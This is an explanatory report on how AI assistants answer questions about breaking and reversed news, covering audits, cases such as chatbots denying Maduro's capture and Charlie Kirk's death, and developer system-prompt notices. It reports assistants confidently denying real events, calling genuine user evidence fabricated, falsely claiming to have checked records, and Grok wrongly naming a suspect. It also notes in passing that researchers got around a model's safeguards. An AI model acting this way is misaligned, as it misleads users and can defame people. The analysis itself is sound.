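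In August 2026 Full Fact listed 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 from before publication and six from after it. Several entries cover more than one model, and the charity gives no total number of questions, so an error rate can't be calculated from the list. Most of the errors concerned images and videos. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook a fake picture of a damaged aircraft window for a real one.

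Models often corrected their answers after Full Fact published its fact check. All the models that had been wrong about the aircraft picture corrected themselves, and Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact when they corrected some of their other answers. But five of the six later entries are errors that models repeated after the fact check. Two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. The sixth entry is a new error: Grok dropped a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

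Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. Google checked this after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were presumably already online, so the result can't show how the website would have answered before they were published. The objection about outdated models is fair for the two Gemini 2.5 versions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was much newer and made two of the remaining errors. OpenAI also pointed out that Full Fact had used the API, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images.

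During the 2026 Winter Olympics, the marketing agency Seer Interactive repeatedly questioned seven AI products about two athletes, using a bulk prompting system from the company Scrunch. It scored 8,943 responses between 6 and 14 February and presented the results in *The Story AI Tells First Is the Story That Sticks*. Lindsey Vonn, an American skier who had come out of retirement, crashed 13 seconds into the Olympic downhill on 8 February. Ilia Malinin, the overwhelming favourite in men's figure skating, fell to eighth place on 13 February.

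On the day of the skating final, before it took place, Gemini and Perplexity reported that Malinin had won. They cited real articles about the team event, which he had helped the United States win on 8 February. The next day, ChatGPT and Google's two search products correctly placed him eighth, while Gemini said the final had not happened yet. All five products that used current information had reported Vonn's crash on the day it happened.

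Seer Interactive concludes that a widely shared expectation is harder to correct than an old fact. That is plausible, but two events are not enough to establish it. The agency also published only one label for each product in each period, such as "Favorite" or "Pending", so readers can't tell whether Gemini gave the false result once or hundreds of times. The large number of responses therefore adds little evidence. Seer had predicted that old stories would persist in at least 60% of responses for a week or more. It declared the prediction supported, although its data end six days after Vonn's crash and one day after Malinin's defeat.

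### Why the error rates differ

The most widely quoted figure, 45% faulty answers, is older and higher than most of these. It comes from *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU coordinated the study, and the BBC led it. Professional journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed answers in 14 languages. The assistants tested were ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). According to a companion toolkit from the BBC/EBU team, the review took place in June and July 2025 and covered more than 3,000 answers. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared yet.

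Besides factual errors, the toolkit lists problems such as crediting a syndicated story to the wrong outlet, refusing a legitimate question and sounding too confident. Counting problems other than factual errors can greatly raise the failure rate. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a test by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed when the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources.

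| Audit | Period | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC/EBU | June–July 2025 | Misrepresenting news content | 45% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Wrong multiple-choice option | 12% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | April 2026 | Wrong answer without options | about 29% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | Factual error in an election answer | 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Outdated or wrong answer in English | 12% |
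| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Outdated, wrong or incomplete answer in English | 29% |
| Search Engine World | July 2026 | Outdated or wrong answer about a changed fact | 18% |
| Dewey Square Group | October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate answer about how to vote | 14% |

The three audits that counted outdated and wrong answers to practical questions found rates between 12% and 18%. Their agreement is some reason to trust the rough size of the problem, though one audit comes from a single author in the marketing trade. All three concentrated on rules and facts that were likely to have changed, so the rates would probably be lower for randomly selected questions. They are not evidence of progress since the broadcasters' 2025 figure of 45%, because the broadcasters used different questions and a much broader definition of failure. The BBC/EBU report describes improvements since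 an earlier BBC study, but warns against comparing even those two directly.

The averages also don't show how much results for the same brand can vary. Claude made no errors in the Search Engine World test in July but was wrong about a third of the time in the Dewey Square study in October. In the ISD audit, 64% of its English answers were complete and correct. The audits used different questions, model versions and ways of accessing the model.

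Differences in search access probably explain the sharpest contrast between the audits. In February 2026, Seer Interactive classed Claude as a product that never updates because it answered that it had no current information. That same month, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 90.4% of the BBC questions correctly with search on. Seer had evidently tested Claude without a working search tool, so its result is of little use to someone using Claude's website. The companies' complaints about API testing therefore deserve some weight, but they aren't enough to dismiss the findings, because ISD left web search on for the five models it tested by API, and Dewey Square found little difference between API and website results.

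Assistants clearly needed to search in these audits, but searching did not guarantee a current answer. In the ISD study, only about a third of the answers that cited no source were complete and correct. Yet Copilot visibly searched the web in the Search Engine World test and still made the most errors. Individual cases make it easier to see why assistants sometimes ignore search results or fail to search.

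### What the audits leave out about reversals

None of these audits isolates quick reversals. Suzgun and colleagues asked each question once, usually within a day of the BBC article, and used that article as the answer key. If a government had withdrawn an order the following week, their data would not show whether the assistants noticed. Full Fact asked twice, but the facts stayed the same between the two questions and only the available evidence changed. Seer followed its stories from day to day, but a favourite's defeat contradicts a prediction rather than reversing an announced result.

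The ISD audit includes decisions that a court or legislature reversed, but the changes behind its worst results were months or years old by June 2026. Its category for outdated answers also combines overturned rules with ordinary changes of date, such as Arizona moving its primary election from August to July. The researchers would have to sort those answers again to tell whether reversals were harder for the assistants than other changes.

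The questions about changed facts also mostly concerned the present, so they don't show whether an assistant can still state the old rule. An assistant would need that rule to explain to a Pennsylvania voter why officials threw out a neighbour's undated ballot in an earlier election.

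## Documented cases of assistants denying or misdating real events

On 13 July 2024 a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Eight days later President Biden withdrew from the presidential race. The Washington Post's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots* (2024) describes how several assistants answered questions about these events as the news broke.

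After the shooting at a Trump rally, ChatGPT called reports of an assassination attempt misinformation. Five hours later it still answered that there had been no attempt, but it had the facts right by the next day. Perplexity, an AI search engine, was asked "Was Trump shot?" hours after the rally and answered that there were no reports of anyone being shot, although the same answer linked to sources and included accurate details of the incident. It gave the correct answer later that day.

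When Biden withdrew, ChatGPT first answered that he was still running, then corrected this about an hour later. The Post doesn't report whether ChatGPT searched the web, but developers don't retrain a model in an hour, so the right answer must have come from outside its training data. Microsoft's Copilot correctly answered a direct question about the withdrawal almost at once. But it declined to say who was running for president, because Microsoft was sending election questions to its ordinary search engine.

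Disclaimers did not help much. Biden tested positive for the coronavirus that same week, and Perplexity answered that he did not have it, adding that the health of public figures "can change rapidly". The possibility of rapid change was a good reason to check again before answering.

### Meta's decision to block answers

Meta initially programmed Meta AI to give a generic reply that it couldn't provide any information about the shooting. In *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, Kaplan (2024), the company's vice-president for global policy, attributed this to the confusion and many conspiracy theories of the first hours, including claims that the attack never happened. Meta later let the assistant answer, and Kaplan admitted that it should have done so sooner. Even then, Meta AI sometimes gave answers saying that the shooting had not happened.

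A block like this is defensible for a few hours, since giving no answer is better than falsely denying a real event. But somebody has to remember to lift it, and during a quick reversal it could easily outlast the episode. A block can also suppress correct answers. The Post saw Meta AI correctly name J.D. Vance as Trump's running mate, then replace the answer with a link to voting information. Some users took the lack of answers about the shooting as political bias, which Kaplan denied.

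Kaplan's post also describes a mistake by a different Meta system. Someone had doctored a photograph of Trump taken after the shooting to make the Secret Service agents appear to be smiling. Fact-checkers rightly labelled it as altered, but Meta's software, which looks for near-identical images, then put the same label on the genuine photograph. The tariff-pause story that Reuters withdrew could similarly mislead an assistant about the real pause.

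### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

US forces attacked Caracas on 3 January 2026 and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked several assistants about it. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, quotes some of the answers that Wired published. ChatGPT's answer began "That didn't happen." The version Wired used had training data up to September 2024.

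Perplexity answered that there had been no such invasion and that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". CJR calls this technically accurate because of the date. That seems too generous, because the date applied only to Maduro's presidency and not to the denial of the invasion. Both assistants also suggested reasons the user might be mistaken, such as misinformation and sensational headlines, so someone who had just read an accurate news report was told to distrust it. Marcus says in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's assistant did not make the mistake.

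Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, had commented on the answers for Wired. In Marcus's view, the models learn correlations between words but lack "stable, revisable world models", internal pictures of the world that new facts can change. Marcus sees search and other tools as add-ons to a system that lacks such a picture, and says companies keep patching individual mistakes. When Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Barrett, it no longer made the error, and Marcus concluded that OpenAI had apparently patched it.

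The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, which produced the CJR article, instead blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. When it asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Searching is slow and expensive, so companies use automatic systems to pick out the questions that need it, and these systems sometimes choose wrongly. Wired had called the false denials "expected behavior" for models with old training data, but the Tow Center regards them as a product defect because the companies advertise up-to-date answers.

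Perplexity's own account supports the Tow Center. A spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged Barrett's question as "likely fraud". CJR reported that the question then received less computing power and that the answer may have relied on old data.

The evidence about ChatGPT is weaker. If OpenAI patched it after Barrett's question, as Marcus suspected, the correct answer on 5 January might show only that the patch worked. The two observations aren't enough to tell, but another test, published the same day, helps.

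Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026) put a series of questions to four assistants. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture. ChatGPT's answers changed from one question to the next:

| Question | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| Had Trump captured Maduro? | Cited news articles and social media posts, but treated the reports as speculative |
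| Was the capture the start of a US takeover? | "Not yet in the strict sense", which takes the capture for granted |
| Was the capture legal? | Called the event fictitious and denied that Trump was the sitting president |

A patch covering the whole subject should have prevented the last answer. The mixture of answers makes more sense if the system decided separately for each question whether to search, so this test supports the Tow Center's explanation. But the first answer fits that explanation less well, because ChatGPT apparently had the articles and still discounted them. Old training data don't fully explain the last answer either, since Republic World gives the model's cutoff as the end of August 2025, when Trump had been back in office for seven months.

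The two diagnoses are compatible, since one concerns whether the model receives evidence and the other concerns what it does without evidence. Marcus's diagnosis is harder to test, because a wrong answer supports it and a right answer can be attributed to a patch. Several cases are relevant to one testable version of it, which is that models fail to change their answers even when shown the evidence.

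### Evidence dismissed as fake

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that the model insisted it was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results from 2025, it called them fabrications and pointed to supposed signs of AI manipulation. Karpathy then noticed that the search tool was off. With search on, the model found current headlines and immediately accepted the date.

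The model could revise its answer, but it gave far more weight to pages from its own search than to material from the user. This is partly reasonable, because a user can fake a screenshot. But the model treated its training cutoff as today's date, so every genuine article from 2025 looked like a forgery.

A model can also treat real events as fictional without telling the user. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes asking Gemini 3 Pro to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. A summary of the model's reasoning called the newsletter "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". The model kept editing, so the user could have missed the problem without that summary.

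ChatGPT was still denying Maduro's capture in April 2026, more than three months after it happened. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long exchange about it. When the writer named CNN, Al Jazeera, NPR and other organisations that had reported the capture, ChatGPT replied that the list "does not correspond to reality". It argued that an event of that size would have led to emergency UN sessions and diplomatic ruptures, and that there was no record of any.

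The argument's form is sound, because a claim that predicts a great deal of evidence is probably false if a thorough search finds none. But the model had apparently not searched, and its training data predated the event, so they could not contain reactions to it. The post omits the model version and whether search was on. The writer's list also gave ChatGPT only the names of the outlets, without links.

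Corrections did not last, either. The post reprints an account by Abe Gurko, a Times of Israel blogger. In April, ChatGPT told him that Eric Adams was still mayor of New York, although Zohran Mamdani had taken office on 1 January. ChatGPT eventually accepted this, but when Gurko gave it a finished article about the argument, it called the statement about Mamdani "factually incorrect" and advised against publishing. On 22 May, In That Howling Infinite asked ChatGPT whether it had changed its answer about Mamdani. It replied that its denial had been too certain, but later added that it had no evidence for the opposite view, which one search would have provided.

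### Grok and the killing of Charlie Kirk

The conservative activist Charlie Kirk was shot dead at a Utah university on 10 September 2025. X users asked Grok, the platform's assistant, about a video of the shooting. In one reply, Grok called the video "edited or staged satire" and said Kirk was "fine and active as ever". NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, quotes the reply in *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025).

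Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* describes a Grok reply that mentioned that several news outlets and President Trump had confirmed the death, but still treated it as a meme. A failure to search can't be the whole explanation, because Grok had the evidence and fitted it to the answer it had already given.

According to Futurism, Grok later acknowledged Kirk's death and then went back to denying it. CBS News found a dozen posts from the day after the shooting in which Grok described him as alive. Grok was answering many people in separate threads, and a correct reply in one probably had no effect on the next, which may explain the apparent reversal.

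Perplexity also had a reply bot on X, which answered on 11 September that Kirk was still alive. In another post, it called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement about the death was fabricated. The company told CBS News that the bot lacked recent improvements to its technology, and removed the bot from X.

Grok also made the opposite mistake. While the gunman was still at large, it named a retired banker as the suspect, citing CNN, The New York Times and Fox News. NewsGuard points out that none of them had reported this, and the man said he was in Toronto at the time. If a developer only made an assistant more willing to accept startling news, it would deny fewer real events but make more accusations like this one.

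### Six models on whether Fable 5 existed

Opper AI runs a website where users can put one question to several models and have them debate the answer. Its *Was Claude Fable 5 released yet?* has answers from six models: Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.2, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Fable 5 itself. All six answered no, and most added that no such product existed.

The page has no date, but it includes Fable 5. If the site labelled its models correctly, the debate took place either in the few days before the model's suspension or after its return on 1 July 2026. The correct answer was yes in both periods.

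None of the answers cites a web page or mentions a search, so the models probably relied on their training data. Opper AI's *About the AI Roundtable* says the models first answer with no system prompt, so they may not have been given the date either. Gemini 3.5 Flash listed Claude 3.7 as Anthropic's newest model family, which was more than a year out of date.

Fable 5 noticed that the site had labelled it "Claude Fable 5", but answered that a display name was not proof of a release. This was fairly reasonable, since a model without a system prompt can only infer its name from its training data. It also allowed for "a very recent development none of us can confirm", which was close to the truth. But it went on to state that neither Anthropic's announcements nor its list of API models mentioned the product, although nothing suggests that it had looked at either. ChatGPT made the same kind of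 unsupported claim about Maduro. Both models would have been accurate if they had said they had no information about the event, instead of falsely claiming that there was no record of it.

The debate reinforced the error. Grok 4.3 wrote that every other response "independently confirms" the absence of a release, and Fable 5 treated the consensus as support for its own view. Opper AI encourages this reading on its website, where it describes agreement among five leading models as "a stronger signal than any single answer". That may be true for a logic puzzle, but here all six models probably had the same gap in their training data, so their agreement provided little more evidence than one answer would have, much like the four reports of a tariff pause on 7 April 2025.

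Anthropic's notice about Fable 5, which Willison reproduced in August, does not reach models on a service like this one.

### Wrong years and wrong dates

In May 2025, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results, got the current year wrong. Republic World's *‘No, It Is Not 2025’* (2025) quotes one full answer to the question "Is it 2025?". The answer first gave the year as 2024, then added that it was already 2025 in places such as Kiribati and New Zealand, and ended by giving the date in San Francisco as 29 May 2025.

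The summary mentions Kiribati, which, like New Zealand, is among the first places to enter a new year, so it probably drew on a page about New Year's Eve 2024. That page would have been right for less than a day. The system then combined it with the true date without resolving the contradiction.

Google's AI Overviews have misstated the current date even though they summarise search results. BGR's *Google Spent Billions Building AI Just To Make Search Dumber Than Ever* (2025) reports that AI Overviews gave the year as 2024 while citing a Wikipedia article that opens by calling 2025 the current year. Search Engine Land (2025) collected more examples, including one in which AI Overviews correctly said it was not 2021 but gave a date that was two days old.

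Android Authority first reported on 28 May that Google's AI Overview was giving the wrong year. Early on 30 May, its article *Google's AI Overview now correctly answers it's 2025* (2025) found that AI Overview gave the right year, though the source it cited kept changing.

AI Overviews made a similar error the following January, when a user asked whether 2027 was next year and it answered that 2026 was. Storyboard18's *Google AI Overview wrongly states 2026 is next year, Elon Musk reponds* (2026) reports that by 7 January Google seemed to have switched off the summary for that exact question. Adding the words "AI Overview" still produced the wrong answer. This supports Marcus's complaint about patches, at least for this product. Google's AI Mode, which ran on the newer Gemini 3, answered similar questions correctly.

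Users can introduce a wrong date. One prompt in Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the Iran war* (March 2026) mentioned "the 2025 fall of President Assad in Syria", and Gemini dated the fall to June 2025. Assad fell in December 2024. The article gives the correct date when it marks Gemini down, but its own prompt had supplied the wrong year.

### Which cases involve a reversal

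The table groups the main cases by type of error.

| Type of error | Case | Search | When the answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, probably from memory | ChatGPT on the Trump shooting | Not reported | By the next day |
| | ChatGPT on Biden's withdrawal | Not reported | After about an hour |
| | ChatGPT on Maduro, January 2026 | Available, apparently unused | Within hours, but not reliably |
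| | Six models on Fable 5 | No sign of it | No later test |
| Denial despite evidence | Perplexity on the Trump shooting | On | Later that day |
| | Grok on Kirk | Not reported | Right and wrong replies the next day |
| | Gemini 3 on the year | Off | Once search was on |
| | ChatGPT on Maduro, April 2026 | Not reported | No correction shown |
| Wrong year despite search | AI Overviews, May 2025 | On | Within two days |
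| | AI Overviews, January 2026 | On | Google apparently hid the answer |

Of these cases, only Biden's withdrawal reversed an announced decision, since he had announced his candidacy more than a year earlier. The shootings and the capture of Maduro were surprising, but they did not undo an earlier announcement. Fable 5's story includes two reversals, but the question in the Opper AI debate concerned only its launch.

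Quick reversals may be missing from the documented cases partly because errors about them are hard to notice. Anyone following the news in January could see that ChatGPT was wrong about Maduro. But an assistant that has missed an entire episode, such as the night of martial law in South Korea, can still be right about the present, so users have no reason to complain. Anthropic evidently expected questions about the past as well, because it instructed Claude in its notice not to deny the Fable 5 suspension.

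An assistant that tends to deny surprising news could also get a reversal wrong. If it has no record of an order, it may dismiss a report that the government lifted the order, even though the report is good evidence that the order was both issued and lifted.

### How often assistants get it right

These cases can't show how often assistants deny real events. People post screenshots of absurd answers and rarely of correct ones, which makes failures look more common than they are. But errors about obscure subjects probably go unseen. The Decoder's *Chatbots continue to fail as reliable sources, this time it's Meta's turn* points out that users quickly noticed the errors about the Trump shooting because the event was so prominent.

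The companies' replies don't show how often these errors happen. Google told Android Authority and CBS News that the "vast majority" of its answers were good, without giving a number. CBS News found a dozen false posts by Grok about Kirk's death, but nobody knows how many correct ones it wrote that day. The audits in the previous section are a better guide to error rates, though they did not count flat denials of real events separately.

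Assistants have also handled startling news well. On 2 March 2026, Tom's Guide asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about the reported death of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in American and Israeli strikes. All three reported the death, although ChatGPT added speculation and Gemini got the time of the strike slightly wrong. All three also rejected a "Geneva Accord" that the tester had invented.

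Some of this success may be due to the wording of the prompts. The first gave the date, described events of the last 48 hours and asked which sources had confirmed the death, all of which would encourage a search. The prompt about the accord raised the possibility that it did not exist. But Barrett's question about Venezuela was also plainly about current events, and two assistants still got it wrong.

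## What developers tell their assistants to do

Companies try to prevent such errors partly through written instructions, some in the system prompt and others in longer public documents that describe how they want their models to behave. These texts are good evidence of what a company intends, but much weaker evidence of what its assistant does. In the withdrawal experiments by Park and colleagues, for example, extra instructions improved accuracy by only about three percentage points on answers that should have stayed the same.

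Few of these instructions are public. In April 2026 Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts for its chat products, although xAI has posted prompts for Grok on the code-sharing site GitHub since May 2025. OpenAI publishes a general behaviour document called the Model Spec, and Microsoft released its own rulebook in September, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

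### The Fable 5 notice, clause by clause

Anthropic's notice about Fable 5 is in the part of the Claude Opus 5 prompt that describes the company's products. Willison (2026) reproduced it on 9 August and said it was meant to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls. The notice is about 140 words long, and Anthropic used the same wording in the versions of 24 July, 30 October and 9 November.

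The notice begins with the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends in May, so without this date the model might deny that Fable 5 exists, as six models did on Opper AI's website.

The account then gives three more dates, for the suspension, the end of the export controls and the return of access, and names the party that acted on each. A model that sticks to this account won't describe the whole affair as a government ban, or say that access returned on the day the controls ended.

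Anthropic then tells the model that these events came after its training data and that it knows of them "only from this notice". This guards against the model treating an event's absence from its training data as evidence that the event didn't happen. ChatGPT made this mistake when it responded that there was no record of Maduro's capture. The notice may also discourage the model from adding details it never learned.

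The next instruction is to confirm the events "accurately and matter-of-factly" and not to deny that the suspension happened. This guards against confusing a reversed decision with one that was never made. Even with the dates, a model given the information that Fable 5 is available could easily treat a user's mention of a suspension as a mistake.

Anthropic also asks the model to give a fair account without personal opinions, as it would for any current political topic. Otherwise the model might defend Anthropic against the government, or criticise Anthropic to seem independent. The model should refer users who want to know more to a statement on Anthropic's website rather than guess.

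According to the last sentence, things may have changed since the notice was written, so the model should check for newer information if it can search, and otherwise suggest that the user check Anthropic's site. This precaution was sensible because Lutnick had kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. Without it, the model might treat the notice as final and miss a second suspension.

The notice is less clear about who regained access. It gives 1 July as the date access returned but doesn't mention that Mythos 5 came back only for approved organisations. A user could conclude that anyone can now use Mythos 5, although the prompt's list of public models leaves it out.

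### How far the notice reaches

Anthropic says the published prompt is one version of its core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, so the instruction to search would do nothing in those chats. The company does not publish the versions for chats with search on. It probably put the same notice in other versions too, but outsiders can't check.

Anthropic's instructions on how to search are also unpublished. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about its prompt, and the model described separate blocks of text for features such as web search and citations. A model's description of its own prompt is not very reliable, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that other versions exist.

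The notice also has to match the model's training cutoff. Willison found that Fable 5.1's prompt gives the end of June 2026 as its reliable cutoff, one day before Fable 5 returned. Most of these events came before that date, so a notice placing them all after the cutoff would be wrong for Fable 5.1. Including the return may be more important for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 could have learned about the suspension in training without learning that it ended.

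Anthropic removed one such notice, a clarification that Donald Trump was president, from the prompt with Claude Opus 4.7, whose knowledge reached January 2026, according to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev. That worked for a lasting change, but when an event is quickly reversed, the developer should keep the notice until the training data comfortably cover the reversal as well as the announcement.

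### Anthropic's rule for other recent events

The model has no notice about most news, so it has to follow a general rule. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic tells the model not to confirm or deny claims about events after May 2026 that it can't verify without search. It should admit that it often can't know either way. If the user asks about something that may have changed, such as who holds an office, the model should give its latest information, warn that it may be out of date and suggest turning on web search.

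An assistant that follows this rule distinguishes "I have no record of it" from "it did not happen". If ChatGPT had followed the rule in January, it would have told users that it couldn't confirm Maduro's capture, which would have been unhelpful but true.

The Fable 5 notice is an exception to this rule. Without it, Opus 5 should answer a question about the suspension by saying that it cannot tell. The notice is also an exception to the instruction that the model say it doesn't know and point to a support page when users ask product questions about Claude or Anthropic. Following either rule would make Anthropic's assistant seem evasive about a widely reported event, which may be one reason the company wrote the notice.

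Other parts of the prompt could make a good answer harder. Anthropic asks for brief responses with brief caveats, and for the cutoff to be mentioned only when relevant. A model might then shorten "Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June and restored it on 1 July" to "Fable 5 is available", which is enough for someone who wants to use Fable 5 but not for someone trying to understand why it stopped working in June.

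### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI takes a more general approach. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

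The Spec also makes objectivity a strong default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because the user seems to want it. If a user writes, "The Fable 5 suspension was fake news, wasn't it?", the model should give the dates instead of agreeing.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Model Spec with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the October 2025 edition is still a useful guide to OpenAI's thinking. In that edition, OpenAI (2025) lists several ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes, including expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves.

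An update in August 2026 came closer to addressing recent events. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention clearer guidance on "false or unsupported premises" and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The word "unsupported" matters because a model without search has no support for the premise that the government suspended Fable 5, but no grounds for calling it false either.

The 2025 edition also ranks sources of instructions by authority, and web pages that a tool returns have none by default. This stops a page from controlling the model, but the model can still use the page as evidence that an order ended. A later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same level of authority, but this rule should not extend to news reports. The old United Airlines story shows what can happen when readers trust the latest date.

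Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. This would be a serious weakness in handling quick reversals. Almost everyone agrees that an assistant should be honest about uncertainty, but it cannot work out from that principle alone whether one report of a withdrawal is enough.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Spec. On its alignment blog, it reported overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover all kinds of behaviour, including tone, so they don't measure how well the models handle recent events.

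### Four policies for a fast-changing story

A developer could handle a quick reversal by writing a notice, or by telling the assistant to search before answering, to report dated sources without settling the dispute, or to decline to answer. Developers can combine these policies. Anthropic's notice, for example, includes an instruction to search.

A notice is most useful when the developer knows the facts firsthand and many users are likely to ask about them. The assistant can use it without searching, and every user gets the same carefully worded account. The developer can also work out difficult distinctions in advance, such as who suspended the model and who lifted the controls.

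However, notices become impractical when there are many events to cover. A hundred notices as long as this one would add about 14,000 words to every conversation, and somebody would have to choose the events and keep checking them. A notice written during an episode could also be wrong within days. Opus 5's notice faced less of this risk because its first published version appeared more than three weeks after Fable 5 returned.

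Another notice in the same prompt has become outdated. It says that a safeguard may redirect a question from Fable 5 to Opus 5, and both the July and November versions call this situation "very recent!" It also quotes a passage that describes Opus 5 as Anthropic's next most capable model, although the November prompt also lists the newer Opus 5.5. The notice about the suspension is less outdated because it gives calendar dates. Developers can't keep every notice current, but avoiding words like "recent" and "currently" would help.

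Of the four policies, only searching first can find both an unforeseen announcement and its reversal an hour later. An assistant that always searches also doesn't have to recognise that a question depends on the date, which ChatGPT seems to have failed to do when it denied Maduro's capture.

The main objection to having assistants search before every answer is that a search can return false reports, as it would have on the morning of the tariff rumour in April 2025. Searching every time is also slow and expensive, and it is pointless for most arithmetic.

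These are good reasons to check the results, but not to rely on memory. A model trained before an event has no information about it, while false reports of major news are often corrected quickly. The risk is greater with obscure stories. The false report that Fable 5 had returned on 19 June came from a small trade site, and possibly nobody debunked it before the site withdrew it.

The third policy is to attribute each claim to a source, give its date and leave any dispute open. It suits real disputes, such as whether the US funding freeze had ended. An assistant that chose one side would have claimed more than the evidence showed. A dated, attributed statement such as "On 20 June, Anthropic listed Fable 5 as suspended" also stays true after the model returns.

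But this policy can create false balance. In August 2026, a search could have found both Greenberg Traurig's guide, which opened with the suspension, and Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 was back. If an assistant had answered that "sources disagree about whether Fable 5 is available," it would have attributed both claims accurately but misled the user, because the two pages described different dates and did not conflict.

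The assistant should first put the reports in chronological order, and present a disagreement only if they still conflict. By October, Anthropic had added a similar principle to the Opus 5 prompt for questions about politicians. Under it, the model should state settled facts plainly and give no verdict of its own on what is "genuinely contested". This is sound advice for other subjects too, although the model still has to work out which facts are settled.

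Declining to answer makes the most sense in the first hours after an event, when a mistake could hurt somebody. If Grok had refused to name a suspect in the killing of Charlie Kirk, it would not have accused a retired banker. Meta had a similar reason for blocking answers about the 2024 shooting of Donald Trump.

However, a refusal leaves the user without help, often when they most need it. Someone asking whether an evacuation order is still in force needs the latest official notice, even if it may change again. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI promises that users of its consumer products will have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Mowshowitz reports that the principles containing this promise are unchanged in the new edition.

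OpenAI has also objected to refusals on principle, describing refusal to discuss a topic as "itself a form of agenda" in its February 2025 Spec, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. That line was about controversial subjects, and a short delay while facts are unclear is easier to defend. Even so, an assistant should usually withhold a single claim rather than refuse the whole subject. For example, it can confirm that a shooting took place without naming a suspect.

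The table applies the four policies to the question "Can I use Claude Fable 5?" It assumes a model trained before the launch and, for the first policy, a notice written on 12 June.

| Policy | Answer on 20 June | Answer on 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | Right | Wrong unless Anthropic has edited the notice |
| Search first | Right unless it relies on a false report | Right if the search finds the return |
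| Dated sources, dispute left open | Right, but may give a false report equal weight | Right, but may present old pages as a disagreement |
| Decline to answer | None | None |

Searching first is the best default for questions about quickly reversed events, and dates make the results much easier to interpret. A notice also helps for a few important events, especially where the assistant can't search. The assistant should rarely refuse to answer.

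### When the notice is about the developer

Anthropic has a stake in the Fable 5 story. It wrote the account its assistant repeats and chose what to leave out. The notice does not mention that the government acted after Amazon researchers got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. That is probably the least flattering part of the story for Anthropic, and a user who asks why the government imposed the controls would need to know it.

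A short notice has to leave out most of the story, which may explain the missing details. This one also omits Anthropic's reason for shutting out Americans too, which would have helped the company's case, so the omissions don't prove that Anthropic was trying to protect its reputation.

The choice of source is harder to defend. Anthropic tells the model to send users to the company's statement for details, and to its site for news if the model cannot search. The company is the best source on whether its product is available, but not on whether the government was right to intervene. A link to the Commerce Department or to an independent news report would have added only a few words.

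To its credit, Anthropic told the model to confirm an embarrassing event and describe it fairly. Without the notice, the model might have denied the suspension or claimed to know nothing about it, and either answer could have looked like a cover-up. Anthropic also published the notice, so anyone can compare it with the news reports.

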